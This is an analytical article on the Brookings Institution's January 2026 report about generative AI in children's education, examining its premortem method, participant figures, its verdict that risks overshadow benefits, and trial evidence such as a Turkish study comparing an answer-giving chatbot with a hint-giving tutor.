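# The Brookings report of January 2026 on generative AI in schools: its verdict, the usage surveys and its recommendations

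## Who wrote the report and how the study was done

*A New Direction for Students in an AI World* is a report on generative AI in children's education. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C., published it on January 14, 2026. Its five authors concluded that, on the present course, the risks to children overshadow the benefits. They made twelve recommendations for changing that course, none of them a ban. The report is 219 pages long, by Newsday's count, and draws on conversations with about 500 people in 50 countries, more than 400 studies and a panel of 21 experts.

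Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, code or video in response to a request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. About 700 million people were using it by August 2025, according to Brookings' *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes* (2026), the official Spanish-language summary of the report. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, a conversational AI built for the public rather than for teaching. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, confidant or partner.

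In the slides that accompany the report, Burns, Winthrop and colleagues list seven kinds of generative AI tool that the study covers, including lesson planners for teachers, adaptive learning programs, assistive technology and administrative systems. The report's single verdict therefore has to cover tools as different as a reading aid for a dyslexic child and a chatbot that a lonely teenager treats as a friend.

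### The authors and the task force

The Center for Universal Education, the part of Brookings that works on schooling around the world, has staff from 25 countries and partners in more than 70. Rebecca Winthrop, who directs the center, led the study. She previously co-wrote *The Disengaged Teen*, a book about how engaged students are at school. Mary Burns, the first-named author, is an education consultant, according to Fortune. The other authors are Natasha Luther, Emma Venetis and Rida Karim. Karim was a freshman at the University of Virginia when she spoke at the launch, so she was probably still in high school when the interviews began.

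The work started in September 2024, when the Center launched its Global Task Force on AI in Education during the UN General Assembly meetings in New York. Brookings describes the members as education leaders and AI experts from government, multilateral institutions, civil society, teacher organizations, philanthropy and business, along with grassroots networks of students and families. Winthrop explained the motive in AI for Education's webinar *Best Practices for Building AI Awareness in Young Learners*, saying "we've seen this movie before" about social media, which took shape without input from people who understood child development.

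Some members of the task force also supplied evidence. The researcher Punya Mishra writes in *An AI Premortem* (2026) that he contributed to the report as a member, and Winthrop presents an experiment by Mishra and his colleagues on bias in chatbot feedback among the report's findings. This is common enough in expert reports, but it means that the task force was not judging only other people's research.

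The Council for Exceptional Children, in *CUE Founds Global Task Force on AI and Education*, described a planned two-year initiative covering early childhood through secondary school. The report came out sixteen months after the launch, and the team concentrated on school-aged children and youth under 18. Premortem exercises began in December 2024. Interviews, focus groups and consultations ran from January to September 2025, the Delphi panels ran from June to August, and a steering committee commented on a draft in September. The task force's web page gives slightly different dates, with conversations continuing into October and the drafting of the final report running from October to December.

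### Starting from failure

A premortem is an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and asks why. In the version Brookings describes, the team pretends that it is 2035 and the innovation has gone wrong. Members brainstorm possible causes, discuss how each might have come about, and sort them into groups. Then they work backward to the present, pick the most serious risks and decide what to do about them now. According to Brookings' *The art and science of pre-mortems*, software and product development teams commonly use the technique before a launch.

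Generative AI had been on the market for almost two years when the task force first met, so the term "premortem" applies only loosely. Burns and colleagues aimed to finish before early norms and practices around AI in schools became fixed, rather than wait perhaps a decade and write a postmortem.

The drawback of this choice is that people asked to imagine a failure will come up with reasons for it, usually good ones. Schools can use the resulting list to see what to watch for, but it has no probabilities attached, and the exercise has no matching step in which the team imagines a success and explains it. Burns and colleagues also gathered evidence of benefits, so their verdict is not simply a product of the starting assumption, although they did look for harm first.

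The research questions have the same slant. AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study, Part I* gives the English wording of both. The first is what potential negative risks generative AI poses to the education of children and youth. The second takes those risks as given, and is about what people can begin to do now to prevent them while getting the most out of the benefits. (On the slides the second question becomes two, one on risks and one on benefits.)

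Neither question is whether the risks outweigh the benefits, although the answer to that made the headlines. Winthrop describes a further question in *Do AI's risks outweigh the benefits for students and schools?* (2026), a podcast with Karim and the journalist Kara Swisher, where she says her team had been asking whether "we" are headed in the right direction. That is a fair question, but answering it requires a comparison, and a premortem is not a method for comparing risks with benefits.

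### Three premises

Burns and colleagues also state three premises that shape their findings and recommendations. These premises determine what counts as a harm or a benefit in the rest of the report.

The first premise is that children's learning depends on relationships and on their development as a whole. Language helps a child deal with other people, control over emotions affects attention and persistence, and relationships provide much of the motivation to learn. If that is right, test scores alone can't adequately judge a chatbot. This premise is also why the team looked at AI companions and at what children do outside school. A member of the steering committee said, "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are."

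The second is that schools serve several purposes. Children go there to learn academic subjects, get used to people unlike themselves, learn how to settle disagreements, and prepare for work and civic life. Schools also give many of them stability and routine. So a tool could raise math scores and still do damage, for example by crowding out conversation between classmates. This seems reasonable, but it makes an overall verdict harder to reach, because there is no common unit for comparing a better reading score with a weaker friendship.

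The third premise is that technology does not improve education by itself. In the summary, Brookings cites cross-country research in which school systems that invested heavily in technology did not necessarily get better teaching or learning. It also cites a 2024 working paper by Ronak Jain and Samuel Stemper, who studied 2.5 million 15-year-olds in 82 countries. They linked the spread of 3G mobile coverage between 2000 and 2018 to lower scores in math, reading and science, and to declines in students' social relationships and sense of belonging.

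That paper doesn't quite fit the argument, because 3G coverage put the open internet on children's phones without any teacher choosing it for a lesson. It is a better warning about unsupervised chatbots than about classroom software. The authors still think educational technology can help when developers base their tools on the science of learning, schools and families cooperate, the tools support the relationship between teacher and student, and teachers and students both know the benefits and harms.

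### Who took part

The slides break the human side of the study down as follows.

| Part of the study | Participants | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Students, parents and educators | 226 |
| Focus groups | Experts | 71 |
| Consultations | "Stakeholders" | 232 |
| Delphi panels | Education leaders and AI specialists | 21 |

The first three rows add up to 529 and all four to 550, but Brookings gives the total as 505. Some people probably took part more than once, for instance an expert who joined a focus group and also gave advice in a consultation. In that case, 505 is the number of different people, and the first three rows include 24 repeat appearances (or all four include 45, if the total covers the panellists). However, the Brookings slides refer to 505 "participations", and if that meant occasions rather than people, the rows should add up to 505. Neither the slides nor the summary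 explains the difference. It is small and affects no finding, but "about 500 people" is the safest description.

A chart on the slides, showing the risks that participants named, lists 117 teachers, 68 students, 41 parents and 72 experts. The teachers, students and parents add up to exactly 226, the number of interviewees, so they are almost certainly the people who were interviewed. Just over half of them were teachers. Although the study is about children and teenagers, only 68 of the interviewees were students, little more than one for each of the 50 countries.

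Another source of data was an internal Brookings survey of 303 teachers in the United States and India, which the newsletter writer fitzyhistory (2026) highlights in *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools*. Only 117 teachers were interviewed, so this must be a separate group.

In a Delphi panel, researchers question experts in several rounds. The experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers, and may then revise their own. Anonymity is meant to keep famous or forceful participants from swaying the group. The result is a considered expert opinion, with disagreements narrowed or at least made clear.

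Twenty-one people is a small panel for such a broad topic, since each member makes up almost 5 percent of it. For comparison, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks for probability and severity. A larger panel does not necessarily have better judgment, and AI experts may know little about young children, but a few changes of mind will affect the larger panel's results much less.

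### Experiences, rates and causes

Interviews are a good way to discover things that nobody thought to ask about. Winthrop recalls US high school students who told her team that their school had banned ChatGPT. They photographed their homework and had the AI friends inside Snapchat, or Meta's AI, do it instead. A questionnaire about "use of ChatGPT for schoolwork" would have recorded these students as non-users. Interviews can also make a danger plausible by showing the steps that lead to it.

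They cannot establish how common the practice is. That would require a sample in which each child in some population had a known chance of selection, and 68 students cannot represent the schoolchildren of 50 countries. Similarly, the percentage of participants who named a particular risk measures how many were worried about it, and the share of children harmed could be far higher or lower.

Causes are even harder to establish. Suppose a teacher reports that her students' essays have got worse since ChatGPT appeared. She may well be right about the essays, but those students also lived through pandemic school closures, and many spend hours a day on their phones. To isolate the chatbot's effect, a researcher would compare similar classes with and without it, preferably assigned at random, and test them before and after.

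In Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?*, Winthrop explains that the team wrote of "cognitive offloading" (handing a mental task to a tool) and "cognitive decline" because participants described their experiences that way. This is a sound way to record what people said. But "decline" is also a claim about a measurable change over time, and participants' impressions are not measurements of that change.

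So the report's causal claims have to rest on the 400 or more articles and studies that the team reviewed. The most serious criticism of this method comes from William R. Penuel, a professor of learning sciences at the University of Colorado Boulder, who reviewed the report in *NEPC Review* (2026). He had previously spent 13 years directing evaluation research at a center for technology in learning. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), Penuel valued the breadth of perspectives and research but found that the team did not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type, which leaves readers to draw different conclusions. This is a real problem because a controlled trial and an opinion poll can both support a sentence about harm to learning, and a school superintendent deciding how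 to spend a budget needs to know which of the two is behind it.

Burns and colleagues had little strong evidence to weigh. In their summary, they describe a scarcity of rigorous, longitudinal research on how AI affects students' learning and well-being. Longitudinal research follows the same people over time, and as GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) points out, ChatGPT was only just over three years old when the report appeared. No study could yet have tracked a child's chatbot use from first grade to graduation.

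The Brookings report also says that nobody, including AI's creators, can predict its dangers or benefits with complete accuracy, and that some of the report's information would probably be out of date by publication. The last conversations took place in September or October 2025, and newer, much more capable chatbots have since replaced the ones participants described.

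## The argument that risks overshadow benefits

"At this point in its trajectory," Burns and colleagues write, "the risks of utilizing generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits." The trajectory includes both the technology and how people use it, so a big enough change in either could overturn the verdict. The verdict is also partly a forecast. AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study, Part IV* quotes the full report's condition, "without proactive and comprehensive intervention", and Burns and colleagues' slides describe a study of what could happen if AI deployment stays on its present course.

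The wording varies slightly between Brookings' documents. In a March 2026 brief on the recommendations, Burns and colleagues write that the "potential risks" overshadow the benefits, which is softer. The official Chinese-language summary, *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (Brookings, 2026), is harsher, using an idiom that means the drawbacks exceed the advantages and adding the word for "clearly". GBH's headline uses "outweigh", which suggests that someone measured the risks against the benefits. Nobody did, so "overshadow" is the better word, though it is vaguer.

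Matt Miller, a teacher who writes the newsletter AI for Admins, complained that NPR had "cherry picked" one line of the report for its headline. That seems unfair, since the line is the report's main finding and Brookings prints it twice on the report's web page. But the headline left out "at this point in its trajectory", and without those words the verdict sounds permanent.

### Stronger claims that the authors don't make

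The verdict leaves room for AI to help children learn. The report describes two possible outcomes, AI-enriched learning and AI-diminished learning. In the first, a school uses well-designed tools as part of sound teaching. The Chinese summary from Brookings adds that the tools should suit children, contain accurate material and have safety protections. In the second, children rely too heavily on AI, often on products for the general public that have few protections and make mistakes. Writing separately in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, Burns (2026) discusses how AI tutors should work alongside human ones.

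The authors don't want schools to ban AI either. They ask teachers for methods that are "AI-aware, AI-assisted, and, when necessary, AI-resistant". An AI-resistant lesson might use a spoken discussion, which a chatbot can't do for a student. They do favor limiting cell phones during the school day, except for teaching. Winthrop (2026), in *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach*, argues for adopting AI slowly, using a motto she had earlier quoted from a Connecticut school superintendent.

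Nobody has measured a net harm, which would require a way to weigh what children gained against what they lost. Burns and colleagues say on their slides that they wanted to start a conversation, not to have the definitive word. Press coverage was sometimes less careful. *4 takeaways from new report on AI's risks in education*, which Piedmont Exedra reprinted from the education news site The 74, says AI undermines children's development in a way that "simply can't be offset by its productivity advantages". Burns and colleagues describe the damage as "fixable".

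### From premises to verdict

Burns and colleagues reach this verdict mainly because they think the risks "differ in nature" from the benefits. The risks, they argue, undermine children's foundational development and may prevent the benefits from appearing at all.

The report argues, roughly, that AI brings real benefits, but only under certain conditions. AI also puts at risk abilities and relationships that all learning depends on, such as sustained effort and trust in a teacher. Children need these to gain much from AI. At present, though, they tend to use AI in ways that weaken these abilities and relationships, so they lose the benefits too.

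This argument is clever because it doesn't need a common unit for comparing, say, a reading score with a friendship. If a child loses the patience to read a hard page, and so gets nothing from an AI reading aid, the loss and the missed gain are both about reading. But the argument works only if every step is sound, and some steps are stronger than others.

### Enriched and diminished learning

The report tells good uses of AI from bad ones with an idea called the instructional core, citing Vegas and Winthrop (2020). The core consists of learners, educators, content and the interactions among them, and the report places parents alongside it. By this standard, AI enriches learning if it increases participation in the core, makes the people in it more capable or supports their interaction, and diminishes learning if it does the opposite.

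| | AI enriches learning | AI diminishes learning |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Children in remote areas get livelier lessons, and dyslexic children get easier access to the material | Students become more disengaged |
| Capability | Teachers save time and use it to tailor lessons, and second-language learners understand more of what they read | AI does the work, so students practice critical thinking less |
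| Interaction | Textbooks become more interactive, and new kinds of assessment help teachers respond to struggling learners | Teachers and students lose trust in each other, or children swap time with classmates for time on a screen |

According to Mishra, a task force member who contributed to the report, its central argument is that AI currently diminishes learning by weakening the links between student, teacher and content.

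The core of the argument is useful for sorting effects, and a school could go through the table before buying anything. But the argument doesn't add the effects up. Many products also belong in both columns. For example, a chatbot makes a student more capable when it explains a poem she has read three times, but the same chatbot can also write another student's essay.

Even the time AI saves teachers enriches learning only if they can spend it on their students instead of having to teach larger classes. The high school English teacher who wrote Mutantfrog's *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly* expects heavier workloads and staff cuts to wipe out most of the gain.

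### Are the benefits conditional?

In *The Risks and Rewards of AI in School*, an Education Week interview, Vilcarino (2026) quotes Winthrop as saying that the benefits are real when the power of AI is "held back, used very narrowly", and combined with vetted content and good teaching. Winthrop's examples include a worksheet that lets a child ask for a second explanation of a paragraph, and children with aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to communicate, who can now speak in class through a synthetic copy of their own voice.

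This is hard to dispute, but it is also true of almost everything in a school. A textbook helps only if it is accurate and taught sensibly. AI would be different if it did harm when such conditions weren't met, whereas an unread textbook merely does no good. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claims about risk.

The report also warns about emotional attachment to chatbots, but one of its own cases complicates that warning. The Taliban bar Afghan girls from formal schooling after the primary grades, and GBH describes a program that has used AI to digitize the Afghan curriculum, build lessons from it and send them over WhatsApp in Dari, Pashto and English. According to fitzyhistory, some of these girls and young women have come to depend on chatbots for emotional support as well as tutoring.

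For a girl in that position, the alternative to AI may be no secondary education at all. She has no classroom teacher, so AI can't damage that relationship. According to Piedmont Exedra, an estimated 250 million young people lack reliable access to educational content. Many of them presumably lack a good internet connection too, and Brookings limits its description of the benefits to communities with access to AI. Still, the verdict fits best where children already have schools and teachers.

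### Do the risks strike the foundations?

In their slides, Burns and colleagues list six risks: to cognitive development, social and emotional development, trust, safety, independence and equity. Opposite these they list six benefits: access, time savings, learning outcomes, personalization, accessibility and assessment.

The claim about foundations fits some of these risks much better than others. A child who stops practicing how to build an argument will do worse in later lessons that depend on that skill. If a company leaks a child's records, that is a serious wrong, but the child can still learn. Unequal access is a problem of who gets the benefits. So "differ in nature" fairly describes perhaps four of the six risks, and safety and equity need separate arguments.

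Some of the benefits are foundational, such as help with reading and a voice for a child who couldn't otherwise take part in class. They count against fitzyhistory's argument that the benefits are "additive", meaning that they improve what already works, while the risks threaten what children need before they can benefit from education at all. The real contrast is between using AI to build an ability and using it in place of one.

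The report is more convincing when it compares children with adults. A lawyer who has ChatGPT draft a letter already knows how to write one and can see what is wrong with the draft. The report, as quoted by fitzyhistory, says students "are not mini-professionals". They are supposed to acquire the skill by doing the work, so they lose more by skipping it. This is a good reason not to infer from an office worker's productivity that a 12-year-old will benefit. Experiments are needed to measure how much ability children actually lose.

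### Lost trust between teacher and student

Brookings uses trust to illustrate its claim that harms can cancel benefits. Its Chinese summary says that AI is weakening trust between teachers and students, and that without trust nobody can get the full value of AI-enriched teaching. The summary omits the intermediate steps, but they are easy to infer.

A program can lose its benefit to a school even if the software works as well as it did on the first day. A school might buy one that marks essays and shows the teacher what each student still needs to work on. (A teacher in the study was "kind of blown away" by a platform that did this for an exam.) The program is useful as long as the students wrote the essays. Once the teacher suspects that a third of them came from ChatGPT, she can't tell whether a clear argument means that the student can argue clearly. Some of the program's advice is now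 about ChatGPT's writing, so she ignores it or stops setting essays as homework. A student who did write his own essay gets comments that sound like a machine's, concludes that nobody read it, and puts less effort into the next one.

In Vilcarino's interview, Winthrop describes teachers who doubt that students do their own work, and students who doubt that teachers grade it or write their own assignments. According to Piedmont Exedra, students lose trust when teachers use AI for lesson plans and assignments without being open about it.

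Using AI to make lesson plans and assignments saves time, which the report lists as a benefit for teachers, but it can also make students distrust their teachers. Some of this distrust looks easy to repair, because a teacher can tell her students what she used AI for and what she read herself.

Teachers also have ways to restore trust in students' work. The teacher who writes the blog Mutantfrog has students write essays in class, on paper, from prompts they haven't seen before. Around three-quarters of the students appear to have accepted the case against relying on AI. Essays that students write in front of a teacher are good evidence of what they can do, so an essay-marking program could then be useful again. The blog also has a much bleaker story about a ninth-grade teacher who used AI to produce and grade assignments while students used AI to complete them. The blogger heard it secondhand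 from the students, some of whom later found it painful to give up the habit.

The example shows how a loss of trust *could* cancel a benefit, but not how often it does. The 74 reports that 16 percent of the teachers interviewed, which would be about 19 of the 117, called the erosion of trust "a significant concern". Students were copying each other's homework long before ChatGPT, and there is no earlier figure to show whether more teachers are worried now.

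### Does present use lean toward harm?

Brookings' *AI's future for students is in our hands*, a commentary on the report, offers an explanation of why the risks would overshadow the benefits. Chatbots are easy to use and bring better grades for little effort, people like shortcuts, and schools reward completed assignments. Together, these lead to cognitive offloading and dependence. Winthrop says that "normal, not super motivated" students often use AI to get through homework.

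Burns and colleagues trace many of the harms to the use of a powerful technology within a model of schooling that has barely changed since the late nineteenth century. One secondary school student summed up that model as "memorize, recite, forget". If they are right, the same chatbot would do less harm in a school that set different work, which is a good reason to qualify the verdict with "at this point".

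The explanation is plausible, but the premise also requires an estimate of how much of children's AI use replaces their thinking and how much supports it. One of the authors' slides shows that ChatGPT use drops during the summer. This suggests that schoolwork drives a lot of the use, but it doesn't show how much of that use replaces thinking, because students who have ChatGPT quiz them before tests would also stop in the summer.

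Other writers have since raised the same worry. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, argues that teenagers are willingly automating their thinking and learning less, while adults seem unwilling to stop them. A University of Minnesota report warned that AI use could disrupt memory and critical thinking, especially in younger students, according to MPR News' *University of Minnesota report warns student AI use poses 'severe' threat* (2026).

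### What the participants named as the main risk

Burns and colleagues also charted which risks each group of participants named. fitzyhistory used that chart to read what share of each group named harm to thinking, and the authors' slides give the size of each group. The last column below is the share multiplied by the group size.

| Group | Size | Named harm to thinking as the main risk | People, roughly |
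|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68 | 65% | 44 |
| Parents | 41 | 46% | 19 |
| Teachers | 117 | 44% | 51 |
| Experts | 72 | 18% | 13 |

The group sizes almost certainly count people, but it is less clear what the percentages count, so the last column is approximate. fitzyhistory also reports that 27 percent of experts and 3 percent of parents named safety, and neither figure is possible if every person gave one answer. Nineteen experts out of 72 would be 26 percent, and 20 would be 28. One parent out of 41 would be 2 percent, and two would be 5. Perhaps some people didn't answer, the percentages are shares of responses rather than people, or the newsletter misread the chart.

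Each percentage is based on few people. One student's answer changes the students' figure by about 1.5 points, and one parent's changes the parents' figure by 2.4. The samples weren't random, but if they had been, the margin of error would be about 11 points for the students and 15 for the parents. Chance could then just barely explain the 19-point gap between those two groups, but not the 47-point gap between students and experts.

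fitzyhistory concludes that students know exactly what they are doing, and that they are the real experts on what AI does to learning. The first part is believable. "It's easy," one student told the researchers. "You don't need to (use) your brain." But a student who knows that she skipped the work doesn't thereby know how much worse she will reason in three years. She may also be repeating what her teachers tell her, and she was talking to researchers who had come to ask about risks.

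Only 7 percent of students, or about five of them, mentioned emotional harm from chatbots, whereas nearly one in five teachers worried about students' well-being. According to Piedmont Exedra, the report suggests that either the children aren't emotionally dependent on chatbots or they may lack "the self-reflective capacity" to notice that they are. It's fair to doubt students' self-knowledge, but some of that doubt should also apply to the 65 percent, because it would be inconsistent to trust students only when they report a harm.

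The experts' 18 percent doesn't mean they think AI is harmless to children's thinking. They named safety more often, but if each person could pick only one main risk, an expert who picked privacy might still be very worried about thinking. The chart compares risks only with each other, so it can't show whether they are larger than the benefits.

### Weighing the two sides

Whether the risks overshadow the benefits depends on how many students lose or gain from AI and by how much. In a hypothetical class of 30, some students write their own drafts and use AI for feedback, while the rest have it write the essay. If one student's loss from handing over the work equals another's gain from the feedback, the class as a whole is worse off once 16 students hand it over. If the loss is three times the gain, because it affects abilities that the student needs everywhere else, the class is worse off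 once eight do.

The Brookings report's argument about foundations is a reason to think that the loss per student is large. But the report doesn't measure that loss or count how many students are harmed and how many benefit, and whether the risks overshadow the benefits depends on both.

They also warn, in a passage that Mutantfrog quotes, that a narrow focus on effective AI-supported teaching could hide the damage that overuse, increasingly outside the classroom, does to students' ability to learn. The warning is sensible, because a trial might show that an AI tutor raises algebra scores while the same children let a chatbot do all their other homework. But it also means that good results from classroom trials can do little to refute the verdict. Tests that children take without AI, repeated over several years, could refute it.

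Penuel's criticism that the report does not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type is most serious for this argument. For example, the report refers to an "existential danger to learning itself" and then cites a 2025 study by Gerlich for a "strong positive correlation (r = +0.72)" between excessive AI use and cognitive offloading. That is a high figure, since 1 would be a perfect match. But Miller points out in the newsletter AI for Admins that both measures came from a questionnaire, in which participants reported how much they used AI and how often they looked something up when they could have worked it out. People who often ask a chatbot would score high on both, whether or not it had harmed their thinking.

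Miller also objects to a UNESCO study of the pandemic school closures, which the report cites among other sources to show that heavy spending on technology doesn't reliably improve teaching. During the closures, teachers had to run whole courses online in an emergency, without training, so the study is weak evidence about a tool that a teacher has chosen and planned for. A careful reader can spot such problems in individual sources but could hardly check more than 400 of them this way.

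Penuel's other main criticism, as summarized by the National Education Policy Center, is that the authors are reluctant to decide whether future benefits could outweigh present risks. In their defense, nobody can predict the technology well, and they deliberately limited their verdict to the present. They don't appear to have published a reply to him.

I think Penuel is still right, because a school system that signs a five-year contract for AI tutors is betting on the future whether or not anyone can predict it. Calling the damage "fixable" is already a hopeful judgment about that future. The verdict doesn't give a condition for dropping "at this point". One possible condition is a finding that students who had used an AI tutor for two or three years did at least as well as similar classmates on tests taken without AI, and were no worse at working with other people.

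## Narrow and wide use, and where the benefits appear

On their slides, Burns and colleagues link the benefits of AI to "narrow" use and the risks to "wide" use, though they write only that benefits and risks "appear to accrue" this way. Narrow use is limited and built into vetted content and sound teaching. Wide use is open-ended, unguided use of general-purpose chatbots and AI companions. The distinction is more useful to a school than the overall verdict, because a principal can't change the course of the technology but can decide what her students do with it in class.

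### What makes a use narrow

Winthrop's examples of narrow use, such as the worksheet that can explain a paragraph a second way, have four things in common: the tool explains the text without doing the assignment, someone has checked the content, a teacher chose the task, and the student is trying to understand the paragraph rather than just finish it.

A use can easily have some of these features without the others. One student uses a carefully built tutor only to get answers, while another asks ChatGPT for an explanation, closes the laptop and solves the problem herself. A school learns little from the label "narrow" unless it knows which of the four features makes the difference.

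Vetting is also hard because a publisher can check the paragraph in an interactive textbook in advance, but not the second explanation, which the AI writes on the spot. Checking everything in advance would mean using no generated responses. Tech & Learning's *4 Studies About AI Tutors Every Teacher Should Know* describes an experiment in which an AI version of a character named Elinor asked children questions and gave them tips when they answered incorrectly. It chose only from vetted responses, and the children who used it answered the most questions correctly. The result is encouraging, but this AI wasn't generative, so it falls outside the report's subject.

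A bigger problem is that the definition of narrow use already includes good teaching. If a program fails, its defenders can always reply that the teaching wasn't good, so the use wasn't narrow. A fair test has to specify the features of narrow use beforehand and then vary them, ideally one at a time.

### The six benefits

The first benefit the report lists is access. In rich countries this mostly means extra help in crowded classrooms, and elsewhere it can mean lessons where there were none. The WhatsApp lessons for Afghan girls probably come from SOLAx, a program described in Fast Forward's article on Shabana Basij-Rasikh and Mati Amin. More than 20,000 students have signed up. SOLAx began with eight courses in English as a second language and three in storytelling, and it now offers a seventh-grade curriculum of nine courses in Dari and Pashto. Its founders hope to extend the curriculum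 to twelfth grade. The sign-ups are good evidence that girls want these lessons, but they don't measure how many girls finish a course or what they learn.

There are more figures for teachers' time savings than for any other benefit, but they differ widely. According to AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study, Part II*, the report cites research in which AI cut lesson-planning time by 31 percent, or 25 minutes a week. A related survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation found that teachers who use AI save 5.9 hours a week, 14 times as much.

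The two figures presumably differ partly because they cover different tasks. The 25 minutes refer only to preparing lessons and materials. If 25 minutes is 31 percent, this work took teachers only about 80 minutes a week to begin with, so even an AI that did all of it couldn't have saved them six hours. Teachers also use AI for emails to parents, grading and translation, which could add a lot to the time saved. But a survey has to rely on teachers' own estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, and few people could estimate that accurately.

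The smaller number comes from an experiment and is the better guide for planning. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review. Researchers gave some teachers ChatGPT and a guide to using it, and experts who didn't know which lessons involved AI found no detectable difference in quality. After the first five weeks, the savings grew slightly even as teachers went from using AI for 39 percent of their lessons to 29 percent by the end, apparently because they had learned where it was worth using.

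The time teachers save does not necessarily benefit students. Fesler and colleagues describe a Brazilian study of software that gave students automatic feedback on their essays. Their teachers worked as many hours at home as before, but they discussed more essays with students individually, and the students did better on a high-stakes writing exam. This is close to the outcome hoped for in the Brookings report, although the study dates from 2021, before ChatGPT.

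The Brazilian result also supports the third benefit, better learning outcomes. NPR reports that teachers in the Brookings study said AI can adjust the difficulty of a passage to the reader, give some privacy to students who struggle in large groups, and help with writer's block. Winthrop has higher hopes for virtual reality. In Vilcarino's interview, she imagines biology students using a headset to look inside a plant during photosynthesis and ask questions about what they see. She calls this AI's "real transformational benefit", though it is still more a possibility than a finding.

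Hopes for personalization often go back to the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who held that students with one-to-one tutors score two standard deviations higher than students without them. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of two would lift an average student above about 98 percent of the others. Cheap AI tutors are attractive because few school systems could pay for a human tutor for every child, but none of the trials described below found an effect close to Bloom's. Burns also points out that many "personalized" products only take students through the same material at different speeds. A personalized program would respond to a student's interests and involve her in designing the work.

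Accessibility is probably the safest of the six claims, although Fesler and colleagues found that current research doesn't examine effects on American students with formal disability plans. A synthetic voice clearly helps a child with aphasia, even without a trial to show it. The AI supplies the sound and the child still decides what to say. Other cases are less clear. One teacher told the Brookings researchers that her neurodivergent students struggle with timing and structure, and like using AI to plan their work because they can ask as many questions as they want. This may help them, but they are also at school to learn how to plan.

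The last benefit is assessment. Burns and colleagues expect AI to mark work faster and more cheaply, to measure things that ordinary tests miss, and to predict which students may fall behind. Fesler and colleagues list assessment among the student applications that causal studies haven't yet examined.

The distinction between narrow and wide use also fits assessment badly, because a student whose exam is marked by a program isn't using AI at all. It fits teachers' time savings even worse, because the teachers in the planning experiment saved time with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. They could probably do so because teachers can tell a bad lesson plan from a good one, and so need less protection from the tool than children do.

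### An ordinary chatbot against one that gives hints

The best evidence that a tool's design matters comes from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial run there in the fall of 2023 with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025.

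The students had four 90-minute math sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems with no help at all. Only the practice period differed between groups:

- Some classes practiced with their textbooks and notes.
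- Some had laptops with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers told it to tutor the student and to follow the student's instructions carefully.
- Some had laptops with GPT Tutor. The researchers told it to give hints and never the full solution, and supplied it with the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both of which teachers had written.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. The table adds the effects the team estimated in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, to the textbook group's average scores.

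| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base students did 48 percent better than the textbook group in practice and 17 percent worse on the exam. The exam loss was about five points out of 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation, which sounds larger as a percentage because it is a share of a low score. Given the margin of error, the true loss could be as small as one point or as large as ten.

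GPT Tutor students did more than twice as well as the textbook group in practice, but no better on the exam, where the difference was less than half a point, with a margin of error of about two and a half. So the hints prevented the damage, but there is no sign that students learned more from them than from a textbook. Students with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better.

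GPT Base seems to have done harm because students copied its answers. Their most common message simply asked for the answer. Its arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its errors of logic did, although students who followed the working should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time, but its mistakes seem less likely to explain the harm. If they had misled students, exam scores should have been worst on the problems that matched the ones it got wrong, and its errors of logic had no detectable effect on those problems.

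This explanation affects whether the result still applies, because current chatbots would get nearly all of these problems right. If wrong answers had caused the harm, a better model would have removed it, but students can copy right answers just as easily. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, gives some further reason not to dismiss older trials. It found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, though both models are now old and high-school students may differ.

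The trial also helps to separate the four features of narrow use. Students in both chatbot groups had a teacher in the room, worked on problems that teachers had written and had the same grades at stake. Only GPT Tutor withheld answers and had vetted solutions to work from. The researchers changed both at once, so they can't be sure which one protected the students, but the evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more.

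The findings are limited because the researchers tested only math, at one school, and didn't follow the students for long. Practice scores also counted toward the students' grades, which gave them a reason to copy. They might copy less in ungraded practice. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, that the team had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". A better tutor might improve learning as well as prevent harm.

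### Later trials of AI tutors

Fesler and colleagues started from 818 papers available in October 2025 and judged that only 20 provided strong causal evidence. Fourteen of these examined students' own use of AI. Seven took place in universities and seven involved high school students abroad, so none of them was set in an American school.

The Stanford reviewers conclude that tools with teaching safeguards show more promise than general-purpose ones, but they rely heavily on the Turkish trial, so their conclusion adds little to the evidence from that trial. In another experiment they describe, American college students who studied with a tutoring chatbot and automated feedback did better on their homework but no better on the exam, which is much the same pattern as with GPT Tutor.

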